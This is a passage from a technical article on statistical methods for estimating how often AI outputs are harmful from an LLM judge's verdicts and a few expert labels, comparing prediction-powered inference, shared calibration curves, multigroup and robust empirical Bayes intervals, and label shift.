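If the curve is wrong for this task, the PPI step corrects the error on average, and the interval gets wider. The intervals are valid even if the cells differ, but the method saves labels only if they are similar. A second version blends the shared curve with one fitted to the task's own labels. This protects against tasks that differ greatly, but it needs more labels to work well.

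Emmenegger and colleagues used the method to study whether chatbots change their answers about the 2024 US presidential election when users mention their race or politics. In each of 72 tasks, one chatbot answered the same 186 questions under two descriptions of the user. GPT-5-mini rated how similar the two answers to each question were in meaning, and people rated 40 of the 186 pairs per task. The shared curve gave narrower intervals than plain PPI. Nobody knows the true averages for all 186 questions, so this study can't show whether the narrower intervals were accurate.

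To check accuracy, they treated GPT-5-mini's ratings as the truth and used the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The shared curve had the lowest error. However, at small sample sizes, every method's intervals missed the true value too often when λ was tuned on the task's own labels, because the tuning made the remaining errors look smaller than they were. Fixing λ at 1 improved coverage and hardly changed the shared-curve method's error.

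Emmenegger and colleagues prove that, in large samples, a shared curve can't improve on well-tuned PPI unless the relationship between the judge's output and the truth is nonlinear. A yes/no verdict has only two values, which a straight line always fits, so a developer needs the judge's score, such as its estimated probability of harm, to benefit from a curve. In the financial domain, the judge's verdicts explain about 14% of the variation in expert labels. If a curve through its scores explained 30%, the standard error with 100 labels would fall from 2.0 to 1.8 points.

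Even with yes/no verdicts, other cells can supply λ when a cell has too few labels to tune its own. Chen and colleagues show that PPI stays unbiased for any λ that doesn't depend on the labels in use. The combined predictive values from the two cells with 1% and 10% harm give a λ of 0.61. In the cell with 1% harm, using this λ lowers the standard error for 100 labels from 1.7 points with plain PPI to 1.2, although counting the expert labels alone would still be slightly better. The combined values gave misleading harm rates earlier, but they don't bias the estimate here because the cell's own labels correct them.

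### Intervals with a guarantee in every cell

Sharing can also narrow an interval while keeping its coverage in each cell. A standard 95% interval excludes a candidate value if the estimate would fall in the lowest or highest 2.5% of results were that value true. *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage* (Yu and Hoff, 2016) keeps the two tails at 5% in total but divides that 5% unevenly. For a candidate harm rate above the centre of the pool, it puts most of the 5% on low estimates, so an estimate near the centre excludes that candidate more easily. The other cells determine the centre and how uneven the division should be.

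Each candidate value is still wrongly excluded exactly 5% of the time, so coverage is 95% whatever the cell's true value. A wrong pool therefore widens the interval without reducing its coverage. When the variance between groups is a quarter of the sampling variance, the interval for an estimate at the centre of the pool is 16% narrower than the standard one, but intervals for groups far from the centre can be much wider.

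Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, point out that a method with guaranteed 95% coverage for each unit can shorten the standard interval by at most about 15% on average. Shortening the standard interval that much by labeling alone would take about 38% more labels. Larger reductions require a weaker guarantee, and Armstrong and colleagues chose coverage averaged across units.

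Robust empirical Bayes intervals start from the usual pooled estimate but are wide enough to allow for its bias. The usual intervals assume that the true values are normally distributed, and if they aren't, average coverage can fall from 95% to 74%. The robust intervals keep it at 95% for any distribution with the same spread. The robust intervals were 12% to 25% as long as the unpooled ones in data on how growing up in different parts of the United States affects later income.

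Intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time on average across cells can still do so far less often in one cell. Suppose eleven of twelve cells have harm rates exactly at the centre of the pool and the twelfth is 3.5 standard errors away, which makes the spread between cells equal to the standard error. The robust intervals would be about a sixth narrower than the unpooled ones. They would contain the true value 99.9% of the time in each of the eleven cells but only about 42% of the time in the twelfth, for an average of 95%.

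Both kinds of interval assume that the error in each cell's estimate is roughly normal. This assumption fails badly when harm is rare and a cell has only a few dozen labels. The guarantee in each cell is realistic only with several hundred labels per cell or a much higher harm rate.

### Labels from a different mix of outputs

PPI and its extensions rely on labels drawn at random from the cell, or on weights that correct for how they were drawn. Developers often have labels from somewhere else, such as a benchmark of difficult prompts. Suppose half the outputs in such a benchmark are harmful, and the developer uses its labels to correct the flag rate in ordinary traffic, where 1% are. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97 in both:

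| Taken from the benchmark | Estimated harm rate in ordinary traffic (truth: 1%) |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 1.0% |
| Average gap between experts and judge (plain PPI) | 9.8% |
| Predictive values | 16.6% |

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations that held the true rate at 50% and varied the rate among the labelled examples from 25% to 75%. The first row still depends on harmful outputs being equally easy to recognise in both sets.

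### Choosing what to share

The methods differ in what must be similar between cells and in what they promise for any one of them:

| Shared between cells | What must be similar | Guarantee for a single cell |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | The judge's error rates | None if the cell is unusual |
| Predictive values | The error rates and the harm rates | None |
| Closeness of flag rates to harm rates (adaptive shrinkage) | The size of the judge's bias | None |
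| Distribution of the bias (rebiasing) | The judge's bias | None if the cell is unusual |
| A curve for the judge's scores, or λ | Nothing, but similar cells give narrower intervals | Valid intervals, given enough random labels |
| Centre and spread of the harm rates (Yu and Hoff) | Nothing, but similar cells give narrower intervals | 95% coverage, if errors are normal |

With several hundred random labels in each cell, tuned PPI is better for decisions about a particular domain, because no other cell can bias its estimate. It may be better even with fewer labels if the developer suspects that the judge misses a lot. In the financial domain, tuned PPI with 100 random labels has a typical error of 2.0 points in either direction, while pooling the sensitivity gave an estimate 2.5 points too low. If the judge provides scores, a curve learned from the other cells can reduce the error further.

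Adaptive shrinkage and rebiasing suit evaluations with a hundred or more cells, where the developer cares about the whole set of estimates. Their published tests on real evaluation data used between 122 and 298 problems. A grid of twelve cells provides little information about how much the judge's bias or error rates vary across cells.

Pooled error rates are still the best option when a cell has only a few dozen labels and harm is rare, or when the labels come from a set with a different harm rate. For a cell with no labels, PPI gives no estimate, and a hierarchical model's estimate relies entirely on the assumption that the judge is about as accurate there as in other cells.
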